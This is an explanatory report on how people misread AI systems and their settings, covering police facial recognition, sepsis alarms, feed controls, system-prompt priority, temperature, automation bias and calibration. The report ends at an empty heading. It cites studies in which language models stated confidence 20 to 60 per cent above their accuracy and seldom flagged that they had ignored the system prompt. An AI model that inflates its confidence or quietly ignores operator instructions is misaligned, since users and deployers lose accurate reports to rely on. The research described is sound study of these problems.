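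In November 2026, inspectors found that UK police forces often lacked the information to work out how much retrospective facial recognition searches contributed to investigations, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

### Human checks and the position in late 2026

The Home Office argues that people protect the public from the software's mistakes. A trained user and then an investigating officer must compare the faces by eye, and officers must look for other evidence before acting. After the test, the police reissued their training and guidance. By November 2025, the chiefs' council had received no reports from forces of wrongful arrests from these searches. But Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports that the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee forces,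 attributed the absence of known harm more to luck than to design.

The inspection gave some support to the commissioners' view. According to HMICFRS's statement *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a match. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* adds that inspectors found a few cases in which officers relied too heavily on the software and acted inappropriately. Twenty-two forces had sent incomplete audit information or none. In a Home Office survey of 779 database users, nearly two-thirds could not recall receiving any facial recognition training in the past year.

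The inspectors could not be certain whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. Because the records were so poor, the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that the checks work.

Police were still using the Cognitec software in late 2026. The Home Office had expected its replacement, from Idemia, to be in use that year, but Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that forces will get it in 2027. The government also plans a law requiring independent evidence that police systems are not biased, and a regulator with the power to pause the use of those systems.

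Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, in tests across a range of thresholds, the new software found every true match and returned no false ones for any group. With photographs like those in the test, police would not have to choose between finding leads and treating groups fairly. They could still face that choice with blurred images, and the Home Office's separate *Summary* (2025) on Idemia leaves later changes to the settings to the police, as a matter of operational policy.

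### One sepsis alarm in four health systems

Hospitals face the same trade-off with alarms for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which makes hospital record software, sells a model that gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model's second version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. To compare the health systems, they calculated the alarm threshold that would catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases at each one.

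| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of all patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

At these settings, a patient who scored 30 would set off the alarm in Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60 per cent of its cases. Each system had adjusted the model to its own past patients, and the systems also treat different people. Michigan and Oregon supplied data only from large specialist hospitals, where patients have more complicated illnesses. A doctor who moves between systems could see the same score in the same product and misunderstand what it means.

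The absence of an alert is also easy to misread. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless the hospital has a blood count result. In Michigan, 30 per cent of sepsis cases met the definition before a reliable score was available, and Wong and colleagues left them out of the calculation. An alarm that catches 60 per cent of the remaining cases catches only about 42 per cent of all cases.

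The number of false alarms depends on whether one counts patients or individual scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a study of the same version, found that 14.5 per cent of patients who ever scored above 25 developed sepsis. But the software scores each patient repeatedly, and counting every score above 25 as an alarm gave about 24 false alarms for each true one, enough that staff could learn to ignore them. Hospitals can silence repeat alarms for some hours, which reduces the number of alarms but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

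### Misunderstanding a setting or wanting a different one

A hospital that gets many false alarms for sepsis has not necessarily chosen the wrong threshold. Let *M* be the harm from missing a case and *F* the harm from a false alarm. If an alarm leads to treatment that prevents the harm, it is worth raising when the patient's probability of sepsis is above *F*/(*F* + *M*). A hospital that considers a missed case ten times as bad as a false alarm should want an alarm at any probability above 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. Another hospital with fewer nurses might consider false alarms more harmful and choose a higher threshold, though both could understand the model perfectly.

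One way to tell a misunderstanding from a preference is to show people the error rates and see whether they change their minds. An investigator who takes a face match as evidence of identity has a false belief, which training or a clearer label might correct. The sheriff's office in Oregon knew that its list would include wrong people and wanted it anyway, so explaining the threshold better would probably not have changed its mind.

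The British forces fall somewhere between the two. Their national council chose the lower threshold to get more leads, knowing it would also bring more bias. But it did not know how many of those leads were correct, so it could not tell how much it was gaining in exchange for the added bias.

Even with better information, police would still have a conflict of interest. Missing a suspect affects them directly, while a false match mainly harms a stranger whose photograph is in the database. The planned British law could address this if it required evidence about the threshold that forces use. Evidence about the software alone would not be enough, because Cognitec's program returned no false matches for any group at a threshold of 0.90, but at 0.80 it returned far more for Black and Asian people than for white people.

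## Do settings and written instructions do what people think they do?

When a police force sets a match threshold of 0.80, the system applies that threshold, even if the force does not know how many false matches will result. Many other controls, such as feedback buttons and written instructions, may only make a result more likely, and users often cannot check whether they worked.

### Why people want to adjust a system

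The best argument for settings is that people are more willing to rely on a system they can influence. Earlier experiments showed that people often give up on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they know it forecasts better than a person. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether some control would change this. Participants used nine facts about each of a group of real high school students to predict how the student had ranked on a maths test, and they earned more money for more accurate predictions. They could use a statistical model, but the researchers told them its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

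In the first experiment, with 288 people in a university laboratory, only 32 per cent chose the model if they had to accept its predictions unchanged. When they could change each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76 per cent chose it. For the second experiment, with 816 people online, the researchers varied the size of the permitted change, and it hardly mattered:

| Largest change allowed | Share who chose the model | Average change they made |
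|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 percentiles |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 percentiles |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 percentiles |

In both experiments, people who could adjust the model made more accurate predictions than those who could not. They did better because more of them used the model, not because their changes improved it. A third experiment, with 818 people, makes this clearer. In the first round, the researchers assigned each person a method, and those who had to use the model unchanged did better than those who could change it as much as they liked. In the second round, people chose their method. Those offered small adjustments stayed closer to the model and did better than those offered unlimited ones.

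Being able to adjust the model also raised people's opinion of it. After the first round, 30 per cent of those who had been able to adjust it chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12 per cent of those who had not been able to, although both groups had used the same model. Feedback may explain part of the difference, because people who could not adjust the model made no predictions of their own in that round and so never saw how inaccurate theirs would have been. The higher opinion was justified here, since the model predicted better than the participants did. But if a control also raises people's opinion of a poor system, they will rely on that system too much.

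### Controls that do nothing

In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues tested controls for a social media feed, some of which had random effects. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed did not match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves, even if the control was fake. Users who blame themselves have no reason to report a faulty control, so the fault is hard to discover.

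Later work suggests the effect on satisfaction is much smaller. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, had 762 people browse a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, and others had a fake version that only shuffled the posts. In the 2018 study, a fake slider had raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. In the new one, the largest difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points, partly because fewer than a third of the people with a slider used it. The 2018 feed showed only ten posts at a time, so moving even a fake slider brought up new posts, which is a real benefit.

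However, among people who did use a slider, the fake one increased their sense of control about as much as the working one, so feeling in control was a poor guide to whether the slider worked.

Merely having a choice does not usually create this feeling. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, an article in *Psychological Science*, reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people in which choosing between equivalent options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds, rarely made people think they were more likely to get the result they wanted. The risk seems greater when people use a control because they expect it to work and cannot check what it did.

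### Feedback buttons on YouTube and TikTok

YouTube has several buttons for rejecting a recommended video, and they do different things. In *Does this button work?*, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, describes testing them with 22,722 volunteers. The volunteers shared their recommendations between December 2021 and June 2022, according to infoDOCKET's *YouTube’s ‘Dislike’ Button Doesn’t Do What You Think* (2022). They installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to each video. When a volunteer clicked it, the extension pressed one of YouTube's own buttons, which it had selected at random for that person. Mozilla then checked how often YouTube went on to recommend similar videos.

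The most effective button prevented fewer than half of these unwanted recommendations. ArnoldIT's *Gee, A Button Does Not Work?* (2022) reports a YouTube spokesperson's reply that the buttons are not meant to block all content about a topic, because that could create echo chambers. This is a reasonable aim, but a user who clicks "Not interested" under a video has no way to know how much other content the click will affect.

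*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) reported very different results from another test, which used programs that imitated YouTube users. Each program watched 40 videos on one topic, such as atheism or right-wing politics, and then tried 40 times to remove that topic from its recommendations, using a single method.

| Button | Unwanted recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu, Wu and Resnick) |
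|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

The simulated users repeatedly rejected one topic and watched nothing else on it in the meantime, whereas Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube normally and might have rejected one video about an illness and watched another the next day. "Not interested" may therefore work well for a determined user but badly for an ordinary one. Even for the simulated users, it worked only on the homepage, and none of the buttons significantly reduced the topic's share of the recommendations beside the video being played.

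"Don't recommend channel" worked almost exactly as labelled. After the simulated users pressed it, hardly any recommendations came from the channels they had rejected, but other channels on the same topic took their place. In a survey that accompanied the test, people who had used the buttons rated this one the most effective. They may have rated it highly because a particular channel is easy to look for, so they could see that the button worked. In the same survey, 44 per cent of respondents had not known that "Not interested" existed.

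On TikTok, the equivalent button is in the "Share" menu, or appears when the user presses and holds on a video. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested it in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, using accounts that first showed an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. They then copied each account, including its history, to compare what happened when otherwise identical users behaved differently. Marking videos as "Not interested" reduced the unwanted topic, usually by more than skipping them did. But when some accounts stopped marking videos and went back to watching them, the topic often took over their feeds again, especially if it was cooking or fitness.

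This shows that TikTok weighs "Not interested" together with everything else the user does, including what they watch, rather than treating it as a lasting rule. That is not necessarily a fault, because people change their minds. But someone trying to give up gambling might press the button for a week, assume the matter is settled, then watch a few betting videos in a weak moment and find the feed full of them.

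### Ways to configure a language model

The distinction between a rule and a piece of evidence also matters for chatbots, whose users and deployers mostly configure them in writing.

| Setting | Who usually controls it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The deployer | Puts instructions ahead of the user's messages, usually out of the user's sight |
| User instructions | The user | Add requests to one conversation or to all of them |
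| Memory | The user and the company | Adds details from earlier conversations to new ones |
| Temperature | The deployer | Changes how often the model picks less likely words |
| Automatic choice of model | The company | Sends each request to one of several models |

System prompts, user instructions and memory all reach the model as text. The model produces its answer from all of that text, and nothing in the software forces it to follow any particular sentence. An instruction to answer in English can therefore fail, unlike turning an autopilot knob, which always changes the target value.

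Memory and automatic model selection can also cause the chatbot equivalent of an uncommanded mode change. A user may repeat last week's question and get a different answer because the product has since stored a fact about the user or sent the question to a weaker model. Unless the screen shows this, the user may think the wording of the question caused the change. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* that memory suits general preferences, such as a liking for bullet points, but that what people want changes from one task to the next.

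A general problem with written instructions, according to the same paper, is that people often write them before they have worked out what they want. The model fills the gaps and returns something that looks finished. A user who asks for an essay may not realise that the model has also supplied its structure and argument, and may then find it hard to imagine a different essay. Jo and colleagues partly blame the interface, because a single text box encourages people to ask for everything at once. Their paper argues mainly from other people's research, and their own tests of two methods for making models more collaborative were small and informal. With one method, the model still produced polished answers too early, and with the other it asked generic questions that delayed any help.

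### When the deployer and the user disagree

Deployers use system prompts to limit what a chatbot does, so they need to know whether a user's message can override those limits. The rules OpenAI published for its models in 2024 gave the deployer's instructions priority over the user's. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested how well six models followed this kind of priority. They added pairs of incompatible instructions to 100 ordinary writing tasks. For example, the system prompt might require at least ten sentences, while the user asked for a blog post about Japan in fewer than five. They also tested each pair with the two instructions swapped, and used a program to check which one the answer had followed.

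The table shows how often the models followed a single instruction and how often they followed the higher-priority one when instructions conflicted.

| Model | One instruction, no conflict | Priority instruction in the system prompt | The same, with "You must always follow this constraint" | Both instructions labelled, and the user's message states which has priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86% | 10% | 12% | 54% |
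| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 7% | 11% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90% | 14% | 32% | 80% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84% | 20% | 33% | 78% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85% | 43% | 49% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 47% | 64% | 75% |

The models could follow the instructions, and usually did when there was no conflict, but putting an instruction in the system prompt was a weak way to give it priority. Labelling both instructions and stating which mattered more worked far better, but a deployer can rarely do this because it requires knowing in advance what the user will ask for.

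The models also seldom pointed out the conflict. Llama 3.1 70B did so most often, in about 20 per cent of its answers, and Qwen almost never did. A deployer reading the answers would therefore get little warning that the system prompt had failed.

Testing the system prompt can mislead a deployer too, because the models had default tendencies. With no priority stated, all six tended towards lowercase rather than capitals, and towards more than ten sentences rather than fewer than five. A deployer whose system prompt asks for long answers could see it work repeatedly and conclude that the model gives system prompts priority. The same model might fail to follow a system prompt that goes against its tendencies.

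These figures are a limited guide to safety. The conflicts were about format, and a model that lets a user have a shorter answer has arguably done nothing wrong. Geng and colleagues tested only single messages, and did not include safety rules or long conversations. All six models date from 2024, so the percentages should not be applied to the models of late 2026. Training seems to make a difference, since the two GPT-4o models did best and OpenAI had trained its models to rank instructions by source. But when Geng and colleagues trained the smaller Llama model on conflicts of this kind, it improved on only some types. It is safest for a deployer to test a system prompt on the model it will run on, using user requests that contradict it, and to test again whenever the model changes.

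### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

A language model writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a score *s*, and the chance of choosing that token is proportional to exp(*s*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses the higher-scoring token 73 per cent of the time. This rises to 88 per cent at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 62 per cent at 2.

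At a temperature of zero, the same question can still get different answers, although people naturally expect the same one every time. Dividing by zero is impossible, so at this setting the software takes the token with the highest score. This removes the deliberate randomness, but the scores can vary slightly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1 gives 0.6. A company's servers often process many users' requests together, and the order of the additions can depend on how many requests arrive at the same moment.

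Such a tiny difference usually changes nothing, but if two tokens have almost equal scores, it can change which one scores higher. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the two answers may then differ considerably. The company may also have updated the model between the two requests.

A deployer who wrongly believes that temperature zero makes a system repeatable might test each question once and assume that users will see the same answers. A deployer might also wrongly expect a low temperature to make answers more accurate. If the model's highest-scoring answer is wrong, a temperature of zero makes the model give that answer more consistently.

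### Sharing settings

A user can get some idea of what a temperature setting does by asking the same question twice. Privacy settings are harder to check because their effects happen on other people's screens and on company servers. Facebook once let users restrict their information to "Friends Only" but, according to Hsu and colleagues, still shared it with outside apps that those friends used. A user could have confirmed that strangers couldn't see the information on the profile and still been wrong about who had it. A lawsuit followed, and Facebook agreed to a $5 billion settlement.

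The label was misleading in that case, but people can also read too much into an accurate one. Facebook also had a setting for ads that drew on data from its partners. Some people who switched it off believed the company would no longer track them, but the setting only affected the ads they saw. Google had a similar problem with its browser's Incognito mode, and a court ordered the company to make clear that it could still track people who used it.

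Adding more privacy settings may increase the risk. Hsu and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, in which people with finer control over their information chose to share more of it. Sharing more may be sensible if the controls work as people believe, but otherwise people reveal more while relying on protection they do not have.

### When more settings help

In the forecasting experiments, unlike in most products, people knew what the adjustment did, how large it could be and the model's average error. Where adjustments were limited, a bad one could also do little harm. Still, seeing the effect of a change did not make people good at choosing one, since those who could adjust without limit made the predictions worse. Dietvorst and his co-authors point out that larger adjustments can help when people know something important that the model does not. A setting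 is therefore most useful when users can tell whether a change made the result better, and not only different.

Trial and error is a weak test when chance also affects the result. Liu and colleagues, who interviewed artists about settings such as "creativity strength", cite research showing that experimenting with image tools can leave people with an oversimplified idea of how the tools work. A deployer who tries out a system prompt has the same difficulty. If a model follows an instruction 80 per cent of the time, it has about a 51 per cent chance of passing three independent tests in a row (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Ten tests would reveal at least one failure about 89 per cent of the time.

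Most users will not run ten tests, and they often cannot test a sharing setting at all. The company then has to make the setting's effect visible, for example by listing everyone who can open a conversation before the user shares it. When a limit must always hold, a deployer can also build it into ordinary software instead of relying on a written instruction. A program can count the words in each answer and reject any answer that is too long, whatever the user types. It can also enforce simple rules about actions, such as which files an AI agent may change without asking. It cannot judge whether an answer is polite or wise, so deployers will still need written instructions for much of what they want.

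## How does the way an answer is shown change what people do with it?

Two products can use the same model and produce the same answer, but one may show only that answer while the other shows how likely each possible answer is. Researchers test whether this difference affects what people do by keeping the system the same and changing the display. Many of these experiments come from medicine, where doctors have to decide whether to accept a system's answer and a later test can often show whether the doctor or the system was right.

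### Different displays for one skin-cancer classifier

In *Human–Computer Collaboration for Skin Cancer Recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues trained an image classifier to sort pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses, three malignant and four benign. On its own, the classifier was right about 80 per cent of the time. The researchers then recruited 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them dermatologists, who diagnosed images first unaided and then with one kind of help.

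| Help on the screen | Effect on accuracy | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's probability for each of the seven diagnoses | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
| The classifier's probability that the lesion was malignant | No improvement | 5.2 seconds |
| Similar images with known diagnoses, selected by the classifier | No improvement | 16.5 seconds |
| How often earlier human raters had chosen each diagnosis | Rose | 4.5 seconds |

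The probability of malignancy failed, probably because it did not fit the task. A doctor who sees a score of 84 per cent knows that a lesion is probably malignant, but not which of three cancers it is. The same score might help a doctor decide whether to take a biopsy. People shown similar images had to work out the diagnosis themselves, and they looked at fewer images as the test went on. The displays also contained different amounts of information, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of layout.

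The screen showed seven probabilities instead of only the most likely diagnosis, so people could also see how strongly the classifier disagreed with them. They were more likely to change their diagnosis when the classifier gave its first choice a much higher probability than theirs. They usually kept their diagnosis only if the classifier ranked it second or third.

The most helpful display could also reduce accuracy when the AI was wrong. In another part of the study, Tschandl and his co-authors altered the probabilities to favour a random wrong diagnosis. The genuine probabilities had raised the median participant's accuracy by 9.5 percentage points. The altered ones lowered it by 6.3 points compared with working unaided, and people at every level of experience were vulnerable.

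### Wrong suggestions in radiology

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on the standard reporting scale. The screen showed a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that the researchers had simulated the AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

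| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to Diagnostic Imaging, the experiment had no unaided readings for comparison, so it does not show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misread anyway.

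*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study of brain scans, did include that comparison. Nine readers looked at 20 scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. Experience seems to have protected them better than it protected the mammogram readers, perhaps because a mark shows an expert where to look and a suggested category does not. With so few readers, the difference may be due to chance.

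A missing alert can mislead people too. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when an AI system wrongly suggested there was no cancer, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71 per cent to 39 per cent. Readers also spent less time on these cases, which suggests the AI's output affected how thoroughly they searched.

Dratsch has proposed showing the probability of each output to reduce automation bias, according to the Radiological Society of North America. The skin-cancer experiment gives this some support, because people took the size of the probabilities into account. But false probabilities misled them, so the proposal depends on the numbers being reasonably accurate.

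### Seeing the AI's opinion before or after forming one's own

People in the skin-cancer study made a diagnosis before they saw the classifier's, an order many designers would expect to protect independent judgement. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with the reverse, using 70 doctors and a customised version of GPT-4, between December 2024 and January 2025. The doctors worked through written cases based on real patients. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other answered with ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then gave the AI both the case and their answers, and could revise them after reading its response.

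| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's opinion second | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| The AI alone | 87% |

Doctors scored higher with the AI's opinion than with ordinary resources, whether they saw it first or second. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. But doctors who saw the opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient. After the second group saw it, their scores on these parts rose in 36 per cent of cases and fell in 8 per cent.

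The order also changed the AI's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, when the AI went first, its output contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 3 per cent of the time. When the doctor went first, this rose to 48 per cent, even though the AI had instructions to disregard the doctor's answers. A doctor could mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. Designers could avoid this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer and hiding the result until the doctor has finished.

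An earlier study used the same cases with an ordinary chatbot. The chatbot alone scored a median of 92 per cent, but giving doctors access to it did not significantly improve their performance. In the newer trial, the AI was instructed to compare its diagnoses with the doctor's, point out disagreements and criticise each diagnosis. Everett and colleagues credit this design for the improvement, because the AI alone was no better than before. That is plausible, but fewer doctors in the newer trial were using generative AI for the first time (8 per cent, compared with 32 per cent in the earlier study).

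### Calibration

To decide whether to accept an answer, a person needs some idea of how likely it is to be right. Calibration is how closely confidence in answers matches how often they are right. If a model gets 70 of 100 answers right but its assured wording leads readers to expect 90, their confidence is 20 percentage points too high.

The usual measure, expected calibration error, puts answers into groups with similar confidence. It takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, ignoring its sign, and averages these differences, giving larger groups more weight:

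ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>g</sub>/*N*) × |confidence<sub>g</sub> − accuracy<sub>g</sub>|

Here *n*<sub>g</sub> is the number of answers in group *g*, and *N* is the total. The readers in the example have the same confidence in every answer, so there is only one group and the error is 20 points.

Readers can be well calibrated and still not know which answers to check. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. Its internal confidence is high for 60 of them, of which 54 are right, and low for the other 40, of which 16 are right. Readers who learned to expect 70 per cent accuracy from every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but could not tell which answers belonged to the less reliable 40.

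Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Readers who trust every answer equally score 0.5, the same as guessing. The model's own confidence, which has two levels, would score about 0.79.

### What readers infer from wording and length

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured both properties in real models. They estimated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible next tokens, which most users never see. Participants read the question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The table shows how well the models' confidence and the participants' estimates each distinguished right answers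 from wrong ones.

| Model | Type of question | Model's internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Short trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models therefore had useful information about their own reliability that their explanations did not convey. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

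In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and in how much certainty they expressed. Readers were less confident when an explanation included "I am not sure". Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for long explanations and 34 for short ones. People may take the extra detail as a sign of knowledge, although a model can also produce a long explanation for a wrong answer.

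When Steyvers and his co-authors then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers' calibration and discrimination were both considerably better. This suggests that products should express doubt when the model's internal confidence is low, although the researchers inferred the benefit from existing ratings and did not test such a product.

Judging the model more accurately did not help people give better answers. When participants replaced the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, their own answer was right 33 per cent of the time, while the answer they rejected had been right 39 per cent of the time. The questions were too specialised for most of them to find the correct answer, even when they recognised that the model's was doubtful.

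### Saying "I'm not sure"

A chatbot's expressions of doubt may be more useful when people can look things up. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) based its method on an earlier experiment in which 404 people answered difficult medical questions and could search the web. The experiment used answers from a real chatbot, and the researchers chose questions so that half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. For some people, the researchers began some of these answers with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" or the more impersonal "It's not clear, but".

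| What people saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 74% |
| AI with no added doubt | 81% | 64% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 78% | 68% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 75% | 73% |

People's accuracy rose by nine points when the AI expressed doubt in the first person. Impersonal doubt produced a smaller improvement that could have been due to chance. Even with first-person doubt, people did only about as well as those who had no AI and nearly always searched the web. This is partly because the study used an AI that was wrong half the time, which is no help with yes-or-no questions. If an AI were usually right, expressing doubt about its correct answers could lead people to reject them.

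People who saw the system express doubt in the first person were also less willing to use it. A company that made its chatbot admit uncertainty more often might therefore lose some customers, even if the change helped its customers overall.

Links to sources give people another way to check an answer. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that participants relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they only weakly support the answer. A reader who sees a link but doesn't open it may trust a false claim more than they would have without the link.

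### Numbers beside an answer

Villavicencio and colleagues compared several ways of showing uncertainty alongside identical answers. Their 192 participants answered medical questions with help from an AI that was right half the time. One group saw no measure of uncertainty, another saw a single score for the whole answer, and a third saw a diagram with a score for each step in the reasoning. The last group saw the answer's text with less certain words highlighted in darker red.

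| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 66% | 4.25 |
| The whole answer | 66% | 62% | 4.09 |
| Each reasoning step | 67% | 65% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 73% | 65% | 4.16 |

None of the displays clearly changed accuracy. Highlighting individual words made people more likely to agree with the AI, possibly because they took the unhighlighted words as safe. A designer adding highlights as warnings would not expect this. A word's probability also depends partly on how many other ways the sentence could be phrased, so it is a poor guide to whether the claim is true.

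The diagram of reasoning steps made people less sure of their own answers, but they checked less. They opened links for an estimated 32 per cent of questions, compared with 56 per cent in the group that saw no uncertainty information, and they did fewer web searches. Some seem to have relied on the diagram instead of looking at outside evidence. The displays differed in how the researchers calculated the scores as well as in level of detail, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of detail.

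A single number can be misleading too, particularly if the model supplies it. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, asked five models how likely their answers to reasoning questions were to be right. All five were overconfident, by 20 to 60 per cent. People answering similar questions were right 66 per cent of the time and thought they were right about 70 per cent.

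The researchers then let other people revise their answers after seeing a model's answers. This improved accuracy by about six or seven percentage points, whether or not people also saw the model's confidence score. But seeing the answers alone increased people's overconfidence by 4.2 points. Adding the confidence score gave them little useful information and brought the increase to 7.6 points. This matters when people risk more when they feel surer, for example when deciding how much money to invest.

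People can learn to correct for a misleading score if they get enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots in a short animation, along with its confidence score. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants had only the score to judge whether the AI was right. After each of 50 attempts, they learned whether they had judged correctly.

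| AI's confidence scores | Accuracy in first 10 attempts | Accuracy in last 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high scores meant the AI was more likely to be wrong | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe how a person interprets a score with the equation

log(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c*/(1 − *c*)),

where *c* is the score on the screen and *v* is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right. The term *b* is general trust in the AI, and *w* is sensitivity to the score. A person with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes scores at face value. On average, participants began with *b* at about 0.60 and *w* at about 0.69. With those values, a person would read a score of 50 per cent as 65 per cent, and a score of 10 per cent as about 29 per cent. In the model, each piece of feedback then shifts *b* and *w* in proportion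 to the person's error.

Even with immediate feedback, 44 per cent of the people who saw reversed scores did not learn to use them well. Chatbot users rarely get such feedback and may never find out that an answer was wrong. An update to the model can also change what its expressions of confidence mean.

### When patients describe their own symptoms

The doctors in Everett's trial gave the AI a full case history with test results, but patients have to decide what to mention. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for medical chatbots, cites a 2026 poll in which 32 per cent of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41 per cent said a major reason was to look up information before deciding whether to see a health professional.

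A user's message can leave out details the chatbot needs. *CARE-Bench* gives the example of a user who types only "I feel dizzy." This is an emergency if the user also has weakness on one side, but brief self-care advice may be enough if the user has just skipped a meal and soon feels better. The chatbot cannot tell which case applies unless it asks. A long reply that combines self-care advice, emergency warnings and follow-up questions leaves the user to work out which parts are relevant.

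The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a test in which Zada and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4.0 incomplete questions like those people ask when trying to diagnose themselves. Expert and non-expert judges both considered 31 per cent of its 94 responses correct. The test did not measure whether the responses would have harmed anyone.

Users can mislead a chatbot by what they add as well as by what they leave out. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* cites research in which reassurance from family or friends shifted models towards recommending less urgent care. The AI in Everett's trial similarly shifted towards the doctor's diagnoses. A user who writes "my husband says it's nothing" may get a more reassuring reply and take it as a second opinion.

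People can also fail to use good advice after a chatbot gives it. In the study that preceded Everett's, the chatbot alone did very well on written cases, but doctors who could consult it did not do significantly better than those who could not. One proposed explanation is that the doctors lacked skill and experience in prompting. Patients have less medical knowledge to help them ask the right questions or judge the replies. A chatbot's score on complete written cases is therefore weak evidence of how well patients will do with it.

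### Which findings will outlast the models

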